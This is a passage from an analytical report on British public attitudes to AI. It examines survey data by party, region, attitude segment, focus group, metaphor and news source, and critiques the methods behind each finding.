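Voters may take clearer cues from personalities than from policies, since someone who knows nothing about AI regulation may still have an opinion about Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. In the UK AI Compass, 44% of Reform supporters had a favourable view of Musk, compared with 3% of Green supporters. But 55% of Reform supporters also wanted to rein in billionaires, so liking Musk doesn't determine their views on wealth and power in general.

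In the survey, people who voted Labour in 2024 were evenly split on sharing anonymised NHS data with companies and researchers, but the party's remaining supporters favoured it by 14 points, a larger margin than among any other party's supporters. This could be a sign of cue-taking, with some supporters following the government's enthusiasm for AI. It is at least as likely that voters who opposed data sharing had left Labour, for this or other reasons, which would change the average without anyone changing their mind. Only repeated interviews with the same people could distinguish between the two explanations.

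Burnham's warnings are a better test of whether Labour voters follow their leader. If they do, their concern should have risen more than other people's since he began to speak about losing control of AI. Pollsters would need to group people by how they voted in 2024, because Labour has gained many supporters from the Greens and Liberal Democrats since July 2026, and these supporters may already have been more worried.

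### The American contrast

Opinion in the United States has already divided along political lines. In 2023, liberals were slightly less likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 they were 17 percentage points more likely to, according to YouGov. This change came almost entirely from growing concern among liberals.

One plausible explanation is that people take cues from political leaders. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025, and his administration has promoted the industry, which gave conservatives who trust him a reason not to become more worried. Liberals had a reason to become more suspicious, because several technology billionaires had publicly allied themselves with a president they opposed. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the group of people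 who call themselves liberal may also have changed over three years.

Sippy and colleagues cite American research that found conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed government oversight of it. In Britain, right-wing people see less risk than left-wing people do, but seven in ten right-wing people say that laws would make them more comfortable. Opposition to regulating AI seems to be a weaker part of right-wing identity in Britain than in the United States.

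British voters could still divide over AI along party lines, as Americans have, if one party campaigned for AI safety and another defended the industry. The American split took at most three years to appear, and Sippy and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before Burnham, Polanski or Badenoch had led their parties into an election. NatCen already holds left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scores for its panel members, so it could find out whether the six-point gap on regulation has grown by asking them the same questions about AI again.

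## Region, city and countryside, and marginal seats

Excitement about AI varies much more from place to place than worry does. In the UK AI Compass, 30% of people in large cities were excited, compared with 14% in rural areas, while Stone describes concern as broadly similar across the country. The 16-point gap in excitement is wider than the 12-point gap between men and women. This difference between cities and rural areas is hard to reconcile with Diffusion's summary, which lists where people live among the weak predictors of their views on AI.

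### Nations and regions

The tables in Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) give a fuller breakdown of the survey that Gilbert and Zandermann analysed. Ipsos asked its randomly recruited panel whether AI was more of a risk or an opportunity for UK society. It also asked whether the NHS should use AI for triage (sorting patients by urgency) to save time and money, even if no human assessed the patients at first.

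| Nation or region | People interviewed | More of a risk | More of an opportunity | Support AI triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 361 | 36% | 17% | 35% |
| South East | 493 | 45% | 20% | 43% |
| South West | 382 | 47% | 16% | 44% |
| East of England | 339 | 47% | 14% | 43% |
| East Midlands | 266 | 41% | 19% | 40% |
| West Midlands | 299 | 44% | 14% | 33% |
| Yorkshire and the Humber | 280 | 51% | 14% | 35% |
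| North West | 375 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| North East | 237 | 46% | 15% | 32% |
| Scotland | 289 | 54% | 12% | 31% |
| Wales | 203 | 41% | 25% | 42% |
| Northern Ireland | 203 | 48% | 14% | 32% |
| UK | 3,727 | 45% | 16% | 38% |

With 300 respondents, a figure near 45% has a margin of error of almost six points, even before allowing for weighting. Most of the differences between English regions outside London in the share of people who see a risk could therefore be due to chance.

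Scotland looks warier of AI than the rest of the UK. Scots were more likely to see AI as a risk to society, more likely to see it as a risk to national security (67%, against 59% across the UK), and less likely to want AI triage. Ipsos marks all three differences as statistically significant. But the same 289 people answered all three questions, so an unusually cautious set of Scottish panel members would affect every result. If weighting reduced precision as much in the Ipsos survey as it did in the UK AI Compass, the margin of error on Scotland's nine-point gap over the rest of the UK would also be about nine points.

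Diffley Partnership's *Understanding Scotland* (2024), produced with the Scottish Police Authority, found that Scots had become more concerned about most new technologies since its surveys of 2020 and 2021 and were especially pessimistic about AI. It covered only Scotland, so it can't show whether Scots worry more than people in England.

Wales had the highest share who saw AI as an opportunity (25%), but More in Common's *Britons’ attitudes towards technology* places most of Wales among the more sceptical parts of Britain. The results may differ because More in Common asked about technology in general, or because the Welsh sample was small, with a margin of error of about six points before weighting. Northern Ireland was close to the UK average on the risk to society.

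Use of AI varies more clearly by region. DSIT found that 69% of Londoners had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 51% of people in the North East, the lowest figure of any region or nation. But people in the North East were no more likely than people in the UK as a whole to see AI as a risk to society.

### City and countryside

Ipsos found almost no difference between urban and rural areas. AI was seen as more of a risk to society by 45% of people in urban areas and 46% in rural areas. Without London, the urban figure would be about 47%. Rural people were slightly more favourable to AI triage, by 41% to 37%.

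The conflict with the UK AI Compass probably comes partly from different definitions of "urban". Nearly four-fifths of the Ipsos sample counted as urban, including people in ordinary towns, whereas Stone's 30% is for large cities only. If people in Leeds are keener on AI than people in villages, but people in Grimsby aren't, putting Leeds and Grimsby in the same category will shrink the gap between urban and rural areas. The difference between the two questions may also contribute.

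Views on some uses of AI vary more with how poor a neighbourhood is than with whether it is urban. According to Ipsos, 29% of people in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods wanted AI triage, compared with 42% in the least deprived fifth. But 47% of both groups saw AI as a risk to society. People in poorer areas may be no more worried about AI in general, but more worried about having to go through a machine to see a doctor.

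### How far London's population explains its views

In the UK AI Compass, 29% of Londoners were excited about AI, compared with 19% of the whole sample, and 71% had used an AI tool, compared with 60%. In London, 34% had no trust at all in the government to control AI, compared with 48% nationally. The sample included roughly 360 Londoners, and none of these three gaps is likely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the design effect.

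In the Ipsos figures, Londoners appear less worried about AI than other people, but not much more hopeful. They were hardly more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society, but 40% thought it was as much an opportunity as a risk, compared with 32% across the UK. Some of these Londoners may have ended up in the "excited" group because of how the UK AI Compass question was asked. Londoners were also no keener than other people on AI triage.

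London's adults are younger, more educated and more ethnically diverse than those elsewhere, and all three traits are associated with excitement about AI. Each trait's contribution to London's greater excitement can be roughly estimated by multiplying how much more common the trait is in London by how much more excited people with that trait are. The population differences below are approximate and based on the 2021 census.

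| Trait | Share in London minus share elsewhere | Excitement compared with everyone else | Points explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 34 points | +13 points | 4.4 |
| Degree or similar qualification | 15 points | about +10 points | 1.5 |
| Under 35 | 9 points | about +10 points | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 6.8 |

If 29% of Londoners are excited, about 17% of people in the rest of the country must be, a gap of 12 points. The three traits together would explain a little over half of that gap. By the same calculation, they would explain about five of the 11 points between London and the rest of the country on Ipsos' question about society.

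Both results are probably too high because the traits overlap. A 28-year-old Black graduate counts three times in the table, for age, ethnicity and education. Many ethnic minority respondents also live in London, so some of the difference attributed to ethnicity may come from living there. London's population mix probably explains up to half of its difference from the rest of the country. The rest could come from Londoners' jobs, their incomes, or seeing more people around them use AI.

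In the UK AI Compass, 31% of ethnic minority respondents trusted the government on AI, compared with 16% of White British respondents. Given London's larger ethnic minority population, this difference would raise trust there by about five points. London's higher trust is also partly political, because Labour is stronger there than in most of the country and people tend to trust a government they voted for. The prime minister at the time of the survey was a London MP, but his successor made his name in Manchester, so the regional pattern of trust may have changed.

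### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Properly separating the effects of overlapping traits requires a statistical model. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) is a two-stage technique for estimating opinion in small areas from a large national survey. *An introduction to multilevel regression and post-stratification for estimating constituency opinion* works through a British example.

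In the regression stage, the researcher estimates how likely each type of person is to give an answer, such as a woman under 35 with a degree, and adds an adjustment for each area. The word "multilevel" refers to the way the model handles areas with few respondents. It pulls their results towards what it would expect from similar places. In simplified form:

area adjustment = observed difference × n ÷ (n + k)

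Here n is the number of respondents in the area, and k is larger when areas differ less from one another. The UK AI Compass has about four respondents per constituency. With 69% of people concerned nationally, k is about 86 if the standard deviation of concern between constituencies is five percentage points. If all four respondents in one constituency were concerned, the observed share would be 31 points above the national figure, but the model would raise its estimate for that seat by only 1.4 points. For an area with 360 respondents, such as London, the model would keep about four-fifths of the observed difference.

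The poststratification stage uses the census to count how many people of each type live in each area:

area estimate = sum of (number of people of each type × their predicted concern) ÷ total number of people

The following example uses invented figures for two constituencies.

| Type of person | Predicted concern | Share of city seat | Share of rural seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 with a degree | 58% | 45% | 15% |
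| Under 55 without a degree | 66% | 30% | 35% |
| 55 or over with a degree | 72% | 10% | 15% |
| 55 or over without a degree | 80% | 15% | 35% |
| Estimated concern in the seat | | 65% | 71% |

Each type of person is equally worried in both seats, so the gap comes entirely from differences in who lives there. If the regression had also shown that people in the city seat were three points less concerned than similar people elsewhere, the city estimate would fall to 62%. Those three points would be the effect of either place or a factor missing from the model.

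A researcher could calculate London's level of concern twice, once with its real population and once with the rest of the country's mix of age, education and ethnicity. The difference between the two results would be the part of the gap between London and the rest of the country that those three factors explain.

MRP can't correct for a sample of people who are unusually relaxed about AI. It also needs useful facts about each constituency, such as how it voted or what jobs people do there. Without them, two seats with similar populations will get almost the same estimate even if opinion differs between them.

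No such estimates of concern about AI seem to be available for individual constituencies. The nearest equivalent is More in Common's sorting of seats into four types by their attitudes to technology:

- **Hopeful:** Battersea, Cambridge and Birmingham Ladywood think technology does more good than harm and want more of it.
- **Cautious:** East Surrey and the North Cotswolds also think it does good but would rather wait and see.
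- **Unsure but willing:** Halifax and Bolton West want more technology despite their doubts about its benefits.
- **Wary:** Clacton, Merthyr Tydfil and North East Fife think it does more harm than good.

The example seats classed as wary of technology elected MPs from three different parties in 2024, so the seat types don't simply follow party lines. But More in Common doesn't report how concerned people are in any seat, and it counts online shopping and banking as technology. An MP therefore couldn't use its findings to work out how many constituents are worried about AI.

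### Marginal seats

Stone argues that people in marginal seats favour more protective policies on some AI issues than people in safe seats. In the UK AI Compass, respondents had to choose between a protective and a permissive option on six issues, such as whether to restrict or allow children's use of AI. People in marginal seats were more protective on four issues and less protective on digital identity cards and sharing NHS data.

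Most of these gaps could be differences either in the share of people who chose the protective option or in that option's lead over the permissive one. The second is more likely, because Stone reports the NHS result and national results on several of these issues as leads. A lead changes by two points when one person in a hundred switches sides, so if the 11-point gap on children is a difference in leads, only five or six more people in every hundred chose restrictions in marginal seats.

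Leads also have wider margins of error. The estimates below assume 400 respondents in marginal seats, about 2,370 elsewhere and a design effect of 2.1.

| Issue | Marginal seats compared with safe seats | Margin if the gap compares shares | Margin if the gap compares leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting children's use of AI | +11 | ±7 | ±13 |
| Avoiding dependence on US AI | +8 | ±7 | ±12 |
| Protecting copyright | +5 | ±7 | ±12 |
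| Regulating AI companies | +3 | ±6 | ±10 |
| Opposing NHS data sharing | −8 | not applicable | ±14 |
| Opposing digital ID | −9 | ±8 | ±14 |

If the gaps are differences in leads, none exceeds sampling error, although the gap on children could with a smaller design effect. If they are differences in shares, the gap on children clearly exceeds sampling error, those on US dependence and digital ID only just do, and those on copyright, regulation and NHS data do not. Only the gap on children deserves much attention, and a repeat survey would need to confirm it.

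Even a real gap between marginal and safe seats might mostly reflect differences in who lives there. Ethnic minority respondents were 10 to 14 points more permissive than White British respondents on every issue except NHS data. If their share of the population were ten points lower in marginal seats, that alone would make those seats about one point more protective. Reform's greater support in marginal seats could add to the difference. Researchers could test this using MRP to compare similar people in marginal and safe seats.

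Marginal seats also differ widely. In 2024 Labour won Hendon, in the London suburbs, by 15 votes and North West Cambridgeshire, which is largely rural, by 39. An average across marginal seats may describe neither of them well. The seats that were close in 2024 also may not decide the next election. Labour, Reform and the Conservatives are now within a few points of one another in some polls, so a seat that Labour won comfortably over the Conservatives could become a close contest with Reform.

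## Attitude groups, focus groups and people's own words

People of the same age, party and region often disagree about AI. Stone therefore sorted the UK AI Compass respondents into the six mindsets by their attitudes, and argues that these mindsets predict people's views more reliably than any single demographic trait. The mindsets usefully describe the range of opinion, but much of their predictive power comes from the fact that they were built from people's attitudes.

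### How latent class analysis works

Latent class analysis assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups whose members tend to answer questions in similar ways. The researcher chooses the questions and the number of groups, and a computer estimates how large each group is and how likely its members are to give each answer. The computer starts with a guess at these figures, calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the process until the estimates barely change.

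chance of belonging to a group = (group's size × chance of these answers in the group) ÷ (sum of that product over all groups)

Suppose 60% of people belong to a worried group and 40% to a relaxed one. In the worried group, 90% are concerned about AI and 80% think it is moving too fast. In the relaxed group, the figures are 30% and 20%. Someone who gives both answers has a 95% chance of belonging to the worried group, while someone who is concerned but does not think AI is moving too fast has a 53% chance. An analyst who puts everyone in their most likely group would count both people as worried.

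Adding groups always makes the model fit the answers better, so analysts use a score that penalises complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of estimated quantities, n is the number of respondents, and L is the probability of people's actual answers under the model. A lower score is better. With five questions and three possible answers to each, every extra group adds 11 quantities. In a sample of 2,774, that raises the penalty by about 87, so an extra group is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than that.

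The method produces groups even if opinion varies smoothly from very worried to very relaxed, just as a teacher can divide pupils into six sets by exam mark even if there aren't six kinds of pupil.

For the UK AI Compass, Stone grouped people by their answers to questions on concern, excitement, trust, the pace of AI and who gains from it. The methods chapter of the online edition, *UK Compass*, says he chose six groups based on BIC and how easy the results were to interpret, but it gives no BIC values and doesn't say how confidently the model placed people. The choice of six depended partly on an earlier Californian study, because the chapter says he kept that study's structure and split one of its five groups in two.

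### The six mindsets

| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned | Excited | Have used AI | Want strong AI laws | Voting intention, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 58% | 81% | 69% | Not reported |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 42% | 83% | 74% | Not reported |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 6% | 82% | 94% | Green 40%, Labour 16% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 14% | 44% | 73% | Reform 34%, don't know 16% |
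| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | Under 1% | 52% | 96% | Green 28%, Reform 25% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 5% | 31% | 90% | Reform 40% |

Market Optimists are two-thirds men and are the only group in which a majority think AI is developing at about the right pace. Alarmed Populists are mostly women, and only 3% of them trust the government to control AI. Pragmatic Sceptics are the most middle-class group, with 72% in the professional, managerial and administrative grades. Nearly half of Disengaged Traditionalists are retired.

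Some of the groups' names are misleading. Stone describes Hopeful Regulators as strongly in favour of regulation, but they are less likely than the public as a whole to want strong laws (74% against 85%). They aren't clearly keener on strong laws than Market Optimists either, because the five-point gap is within the margin of error of about nine points. The two groups differ more on pace, with 57% of Hopeful Regulators thinking AI is moving too fast, compared with 28% of Market Optimists.

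The Uncertain Middle may partly reflect how people fill in surveys. In this group, 44% were unsure who would benefit from AI, 30% about its pace and 17% about laws. Some probably have no settled opinion. Others may have ticked "not sure" to get through a very long questionnaire, and people who do that would form a group in a survey on almost any subject.

*UK Compass* also profiles each mindset's values and emotions, which the survey didn't measure. Stone estimated the values from how people of similar age, sex, education and politics answer the European Social Survey, then adjusted the results to fit each group's views on AI. The profiles therefore can't be evidence that shared values unite the members of each group.

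### Whether mindsets predict more than demographics

Concern about AI differs by 70 points between the most and least worried mindsets, compared with 20 points between age groups and 10 between women and men. But concern helped to define the mindsets, as did excitement, trust, and views on AI's pace and who benefits from it, so large gaps on any of these were almost guaranteed. Support for AI laws is so closely related to these attitudes that it isn't much of a test of the mindsets either.

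Comparing mindsets with one demographic trait at a time also makes demographics look weaker than they are, because each mindset combines several answers. Women and men differ by 22 points on the share excited minus the share concerned. Diffusion's British scores for combinations of sex, age and education range from −7 to −79, a span of 72 points. The mindsets still have a wider span, at 129 points, but this question helped to define them.

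Demographics can also predict the metaphors people use for AI better than mindsets do, although Stone claims that mindsets are the better predictor. In his survey, being over 55 predicted describing AI as something fake better than being a Disengaged Traditionalist did. About 8% of people overall described AI this way. The figure was 15% among Disengaged Traditionalists and about 6% among everyone else, compared with 15% among over-55s and about 4% among younger people.

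Voting is a better test because it isn't an opinion about AI. Disengaged Traditionalists were much more likely than average to support Reform, but two-thirds of them are over 55, and only 48% are middle-class, the lowest share of the six groups. Stone doesn't compare them with other people of the same age and background, so the result doesn't show that their view of AI helps predict how they vote, beyond what their age and background already predict.

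To test the mindsets fairly, a researcher would form them using half the sample and then predict something unrelated to AI in the other half, such as who signed a petition. The researcher would first predict this from age, sex, education, ethnicity and region together, and then measure how much adding the mindsets improved the prediction. It would also be worth checking whether the six mindsets predict better than the single question about being concerned or excited.

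### The Californian groups

The Californian study didn't run this test either. *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), by TechEquity, one of the partners in that study, calls gender the biggest predictor of whether people are excited or concerned. That conclusion came from a program that repeatedly splits the sample by whichever trait best separates the answers. The program used demographic and behavioural traits, such as age and technology use, but not the mindsets, so it didn't test whether gender predicts people's answers better than the mindsets do.

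Diffusion's *California AI Compass* surveyed 1,400 adults in spring 2025 and grouped them using k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several average profiles. The researchers tried four, five and six groups and chose five. Four of the five groups' names were reused in Britain.

| Mindset | Share of adults, California | Share of adults, UK | Excited, California | Excited, UK | Have used a chatbot, California | Have used AI, UK |
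|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 16% | 72% | 58% | 87% | 81% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 13% | 68% | 42% | Not reported | 83% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 14% | 16% | 12% | 6% | 58% | 82% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 20% | 2% | Under 1% | 41% | 52% |

Stone says that the British groups closely mirror the Californian ones. That is fair for Market Optimists and Alarmed Populists, but the other two groups differ in makeup. Californian Pragmatic Sceptics are mostly young people without degrees and are less likely than average to have used a chatbot, while their British counterparts are the most middle-class group and far more likely than average to have used AI. Hopeful Regulators are 64% male in California, but women are overrepresented among them in Britain.

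The four names shared by the British and Californian analyses are weak evidence that the groups are real, because only two of them clearly describe similar people and the British analysis borrowed its structure from the Californian one. A second British segmentation would be a better check. The closest equivalent, from More in Common, sorts constituencies rather than people into four types.

### What people said in the focus groups

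Each of the five focus groups in April 2026 had eight to 12 members, who talked on Zoom for two hours and received £50. Recruiters matched people to a mindset using the survey questions that best identified it.

The 48 participants talked mostly about things already happening to them or to people they knew. A jobseeker received a rejection before she had finished submitting her application, and concluded that a computer had screened her out. A GP described a trainee who had put a patient's blood results into ChatGPT without asking anyone, and wondered who would have been responsible if the answer had been wrong. A retired man said that his 83-year-old father, who can't read, struggles with his surgery's automated phone system. Another participant had noticed people dismissing a genuine post by Donald Trump as AI-generated.

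These stories show what people believe, not how often AI causes harm. The jobseeker was guessing, and an automated phone menu may not use AI. The moderator also prompted some of the agreement. When the moderator began to read out a scenario about insurers using personal data to set prices, everyone in the room already believed it was happening, but it is unclear how many would have raised it themselves.

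Participants were more hopeful about AI that might fill gaps in public services. A clinician in Scotland was testing a system that could cut the wait for a child's first mental health appointment from 18 weeks to 12. A grandmother whose family faced dementia care costs of £3,000 a week wondered about robot carers.

Participants mostly dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, but people may keep quiet about their fears when someone else in the group calls an idea silly. A university researcher thought the AI safety field paid too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes, but that people focused on present harms were missing something too.

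Two of the groups were made up largely of professionals, including a machine-learning engineer, a policy adviser, a civil servant and an employment lawyer. They could explain in detail what a regulator should do, but they were hardly typical of people with the mindsets they were meant to represent. For example, only 22% of Hopeful Regulators work in technology or biotech.

Nobody in the five groups could name a public figure they trusted on AI. This suggests that such trust is rare, but even a random sample of 48 people would have about a one in 12 chance of missing a view held by 5% of adults. Focus groups are better at uncovering people's reasons, and a later survey can measure how many people share them. One good survey question would be whether people agree that "you can always switch it off".

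Stone draws a more ambitious conclusion from the transcripts, that campaigners should name a powerful opponent and avoid presenting AI as the one doing the harm. He extracted 282 chains of reasoning, each leading from something concrete, such as ChatGPT, to a value, such as control over one's own life. He also judged whether each participant thought institutions could still act on AI. Thirteen did, nine didn't and 26 were mixed. People who talked about the rich and powerful tended to want action, while people who talked about AI itself tended to be resigned.

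The evidence for this is thin because it comes from groups of only 13 and nine people. His map includes a link if it came up three times and at least two participants made it. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that naming billionaires makes a resigned person want to act, since people who already want action may be more inclined to blame billionaires.

Stone moderated the groups, coded what people said and classified the participants. He used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to cross-check the coding, and acknowledges that a single coder's work is interpretive. Having a second person code the transcripts without seeing his results would be a stronger check.

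### Brains, machines, monsters and fakes

Stone also looked for metaphors in the survey answers that explained AI to a friend, and could code 2,758 of them. Coding involves finding the words that people use figuratively, then assigning them to a category. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) derived 49 categories from 685 metaphors in a database and 82 earlier studies. The UK AI Compass used a version with 50 categories.

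| Type of metaphor | Public | Politicians and other elites | Example from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain or body | 24% | 5% | "Computers trying to be human" |
| Machine | 22% | 8% | "It's like autocorrect, only on a much larger scale" |
| Myth or monster | 11% | Not reported | "robots running the world" |
| Fake | 8% | Not reported | "Something that looks and sounds real but isn't" |
| Power and hierarchy | 8% | 0% | "like having a digital assistant, or junior helper" |
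| Journey | 2% | 19% | Not reported |
| Race | Almost none | 6% | Not reported |

These are not always clearly metaphors. AI runs on machines, so calling it a tool or a system is almost literal. The term "artificial intelligence" is itself a comparison between a computer and a mind, and is hard to explain without mentioning thinking or learning.

Stone's interpretations can go well beyond people's words. One person called AI "a computer system which is fed data by humans", and Stone counted this as an animal metaphor because of the word "fed". He found animal metaphors in 10% of Pragmatic Sceptics' answers (roughly 45 people) and suggested that the group sees AI as a creature that could bite. But engineers also talk about feeding data into a computer, usually without meaning to compare it to an animal.

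The "fake" category has a similar problem. Stone thinks that many Disengaged Traditionalists regard AI as a sham, and suggests that campaigners could present regulation as protection from snake oil. But one of his examples, "fake news and doctored pictures", describes what people make with AI, and someone who says this may think that AI works alarmingly well.

Whether another coder would make the same choices is unknown, because Stone gives no figure for agreement between coders. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for agreement by luck:

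kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agreed on 80% of the answers and would have agreed on 20% by chance, kappa would be 0.75, which most researchers would accept. Even without a kappa figure, the broad result that people compare AI to minds and machines is believable, but differences of a few points between groups can't be interpreted reliably.

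### How politicians talk about AI

*UK Compass* reports that politicians and other elites talk about AI as a journey about eight times as often as the public does, and that the race metaphor is especially common in industry. Stone concludes that a minister who promises to chart a responsible course on AI isn't using the public's language.

However, the public were explaining what AI is, while politicians were mostly discussing what to do about it. Anyone discussing plans is likely to mention next steps and the road ahead, and a minister explaining AI to a friend might well compare it to a brain. Asking MPs the survey question, or asking the public what the government should do about AI, would give a fairer comparison.

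The elite sample is also small, with 465 metaphors from six kinds of source, including parliamentary debates, company executives, civil servants and academics. Each kind supplied fewer than 80 on average, so the sample is weak evidence about politicians in particular. It may not be entirely British either, because Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, used speech and writing from the EU, the UK and the United States. Stone treats the comparison as a guide to the direction of the difference, not its exact size.

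He puts the most emphasis on the finding that no elite metaphor was about power, compared with about 8% of the public's. He thinks the public is asking who will be in charge and elites are avoiding the question. But his example of the public's language compares AI to a junior helper, and someone who says that is probably thinking about getting work done rather than who will be in charge.

### YouGov's AI interviewer

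YouGov used AI to conduct 1,263 interviews with members of its UK panel between 15 and 30 April 2026. The interviewer asked people to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then asked up to 12 follow-up questions based on their replies. Software sorted the conversations into 14 themes.

| Theme | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| Everyday help and productivity | 53% |
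| Misuse and online harms | 32% |
| Jobs and the economy | 31% |
| Regulation and corporate power | 27% |
| Safety and catastrophic risk | 26% |
| Health, science and public services | 22% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 18% |
| Environment | 15% |
| Creative work and ownership | 10% |

About a quarter of the interviewees brought up catastrophic risk, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary people find the subject silly. One man in Scotland compared safe AI to drinking water and unsafe AI to a tsunami heading for his house. But the catastrophic risk theme also covers weapons and military use, so it includes people who were worried about drones rather than losing control of AI. The opening question probably also encouraged big subjects, since people who imagine talking to the head of an AI company may feel they should discuss the future of humanity.

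People who raised catastrophic risk mentioned it about six times each, from which YouGov infers that they spent at least half of the interview on it. But one long answer can contain several mentions, and an interviewer that follows up on whatever people say will keep them on the same subject.

YouGov says its interviewees were not representative of the country, because they had chosen to talk to an AI. People who avoid AI tend to be more worried about it, and most of them would have stayed away, which may help explain why productivity was the most common theme. But people with strong fears may have been keen to take part, so it isn't clear whether the 26% is too high or too low for the whole population.

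## News sources and social media

The six mindsets use different social media, and people in marginal seats watch more television news than people in safe seats. Age probably explains much of the difference. It is hard to tell whether news coverage makes British people worry about AI, because few surveys seem to compare concern among people who use different news sources.

### Platforms used by the mindsets

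Stone charted the platforms that people in five of the mindsets use, leaving out the Uncertain Middle.

| Platform | Lowest of the five mindsets | Highest of the five mindsets |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 45% | 72% |
| Facebook | 54% | 72% |
| Instagram | 38% | 63% |
| TikTok | 14% | 39% (Hopeful Regulators) |
| Reddit | 5% (Disengaged Traditionalists) | 32% (Pragmatic Sceptics) |
| Bluesky | 1% | 10% (Pragmatic Sceptics) |

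The 27-point gap on Reddit, a discussion site, is far too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about seven points even after correcting for the design effect. But Disengaged Traditionalists are mostly over 55, while Pragmatic Sceptics are among the youngest and most middle-class people in the survey, so the two groups would probably differ in their use of Reddit whatever they thought of AI.

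Concern about AI varies between the groups that use newer platforms the most. Fewer than half of Hopeful Regulators, who use TikTok the most, are concerned, compared with four in five Pragmatic Sceptics, who use Reddit the most.

More than half of every mindset in the chart uses Facebook. Stone calls Disengaged Traditionalists "overwhelmingly Facebook-dependent" because 67% of them use it, but 72% of another mindset does too. The figures also don't measure how much people use Facebook, so someone who opens it once a month counts the same as someone who gets all their news there.

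### News habits in marginal and safe seats

The UK AI Compass asked how often people watched television news and whether they used social media for news. In marginal seats, 45% watched television news every day, compared with 35% in safe seats. People in marginal seats were also more likely not to use social media for news (42%, compared with 32% in safe seats). Each ten-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so both differences are probably real but could be much smaller than ten points.

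Stone overstates the problem in warning that messages sent mainly through Reddit, TikTok or Bluesky will "systematically miss" voters in marginal seats. If 42% of those voters don't use social media for news, more than half may well do so. A campaign that relied on these platforms would have a similar problem in safe seats, where about a third of people don't get news from social media.

### The estimated newspaper profiles

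The survey did not ask which newspapers people read or which broadcasters they followed. Stone estimated this for each mindset from the News Consumption Survey, which the communications regulator Ofcom ran between November 2024 and April 2025. The basic calculation is:

estimated readership = sum of (share of the mindset in each group × readership in that group)

Suppose 25% of over-55s and 10% of younger people read a particular newspaper. Over-55s make up 67% of Disengaged Traditionalists and 44% of Alarmed Populists, so estimated readership would be 20% in the first group and 17% in the second. Stone made similar estimates from sex, location, social grade and voting intention, then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

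This method assumes that people with the same background read the same newspapers whatever they think of AI. It therefore can't show whether a newspaper's readers are more worried than similar people who don't read it. If a profile shows that people with a worried mindset read a certain newspaper more, that may only mean that they and the newspaper's readers both tend to be old.

The estimates are also imprecise. When Stone tested the method on opinions about ten institutions, which the survey had measured directly, it was wrong by about ten points on average. The correlation between estimates and real answers was 0.72, so the estimates captured about half of the variation (0.72² = 0.52). The average error is much larger than the three-point difference in the example. The error for newspapers could be larger or smaller, since Stone had no readership figures to test against. His confidence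 intervals for newspapers and broadcasters cover only sampling error, not mistakes in the method. Stone accepts that the profiles give only a rough direction, but even the direction is weak evidence.

The survey's best direct evidence on a particular news source is what people think of the BBC. Its net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable views) was +16 among Pragmatic Sceptics, who are very worried about AI, and +15 among Market Optimists, who are far less worried. Among Alarmed Populists, the most worried mindset, it was −21. Liking a broadcaster isn't the same as watching it, but these figures give no sign that people who like the BBC are especially worried or especially relaxed about AI.

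### Asking people directly

A pollster could easily find out whether concern about AI differs between users of different news sources by adding a question about AI to a survey that asks where people get their news. The Reuters Institute (2025), which studies journalism, uses a British questionnaire with separate answers for printed newspapers, radio bulletins, broadcasters' websites, podcasts and social media.

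Comparing individual newspapers would take a much larger sample. Press Gazette reports a survey in which only 1,853 of 4,573 adults named a newspaper they read, with the Daily Mail the most common answer. At that rate, about 810 people in a poll of 2,000 would name one. If a fifth of them read the same newspaper, the poll would include about 160 of its readers, and the margin of error on their level of concern would be about 11 points, using the UK AI Compass's design effect. Online audiences are also scattered. Only three brands, including Sky News, reach more than 10% of the online news audience each week, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 profile of the UK.

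Broader categories would be more practical, because 41% of adults in the Press Gazette survey said they got news from newspapers, in print or online, and 42% from broadcast news channels.

People increasingly use AI to look things up, which makes it harder to compare concern between news audiences. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people using generative AI to find information every week more than doubled in a year, to 24%, across six countries including the UK. People who get their news online may be more likely to use chatbots, and chatbot users tend to be less worried about AI. A gap in concern between online and television audiences could therefore come from their use of AI rather than from the news they follow.

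### How the British press covers AI risks

Nearly 60% of articles on AI from six mainstream British outlets over eight months in 2018 were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a later period, January 2022 to October 2024, and includes only articles that reported some harm or risk from AI. The researchers searched a news database for 40 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and used the AI model GPT-4o to summarise each harm and sort it into one of seven categories. The model's sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a test sample of 300 harms. The British sample has 2,114 articles from 18 outlets, and an article could count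 in more than one category.

| Type of risk | Share of UK articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 38.0% | Disinformation, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.8% | Job losses, concentrated power, energy use |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 21.2% | Biased decisions, hate speech |
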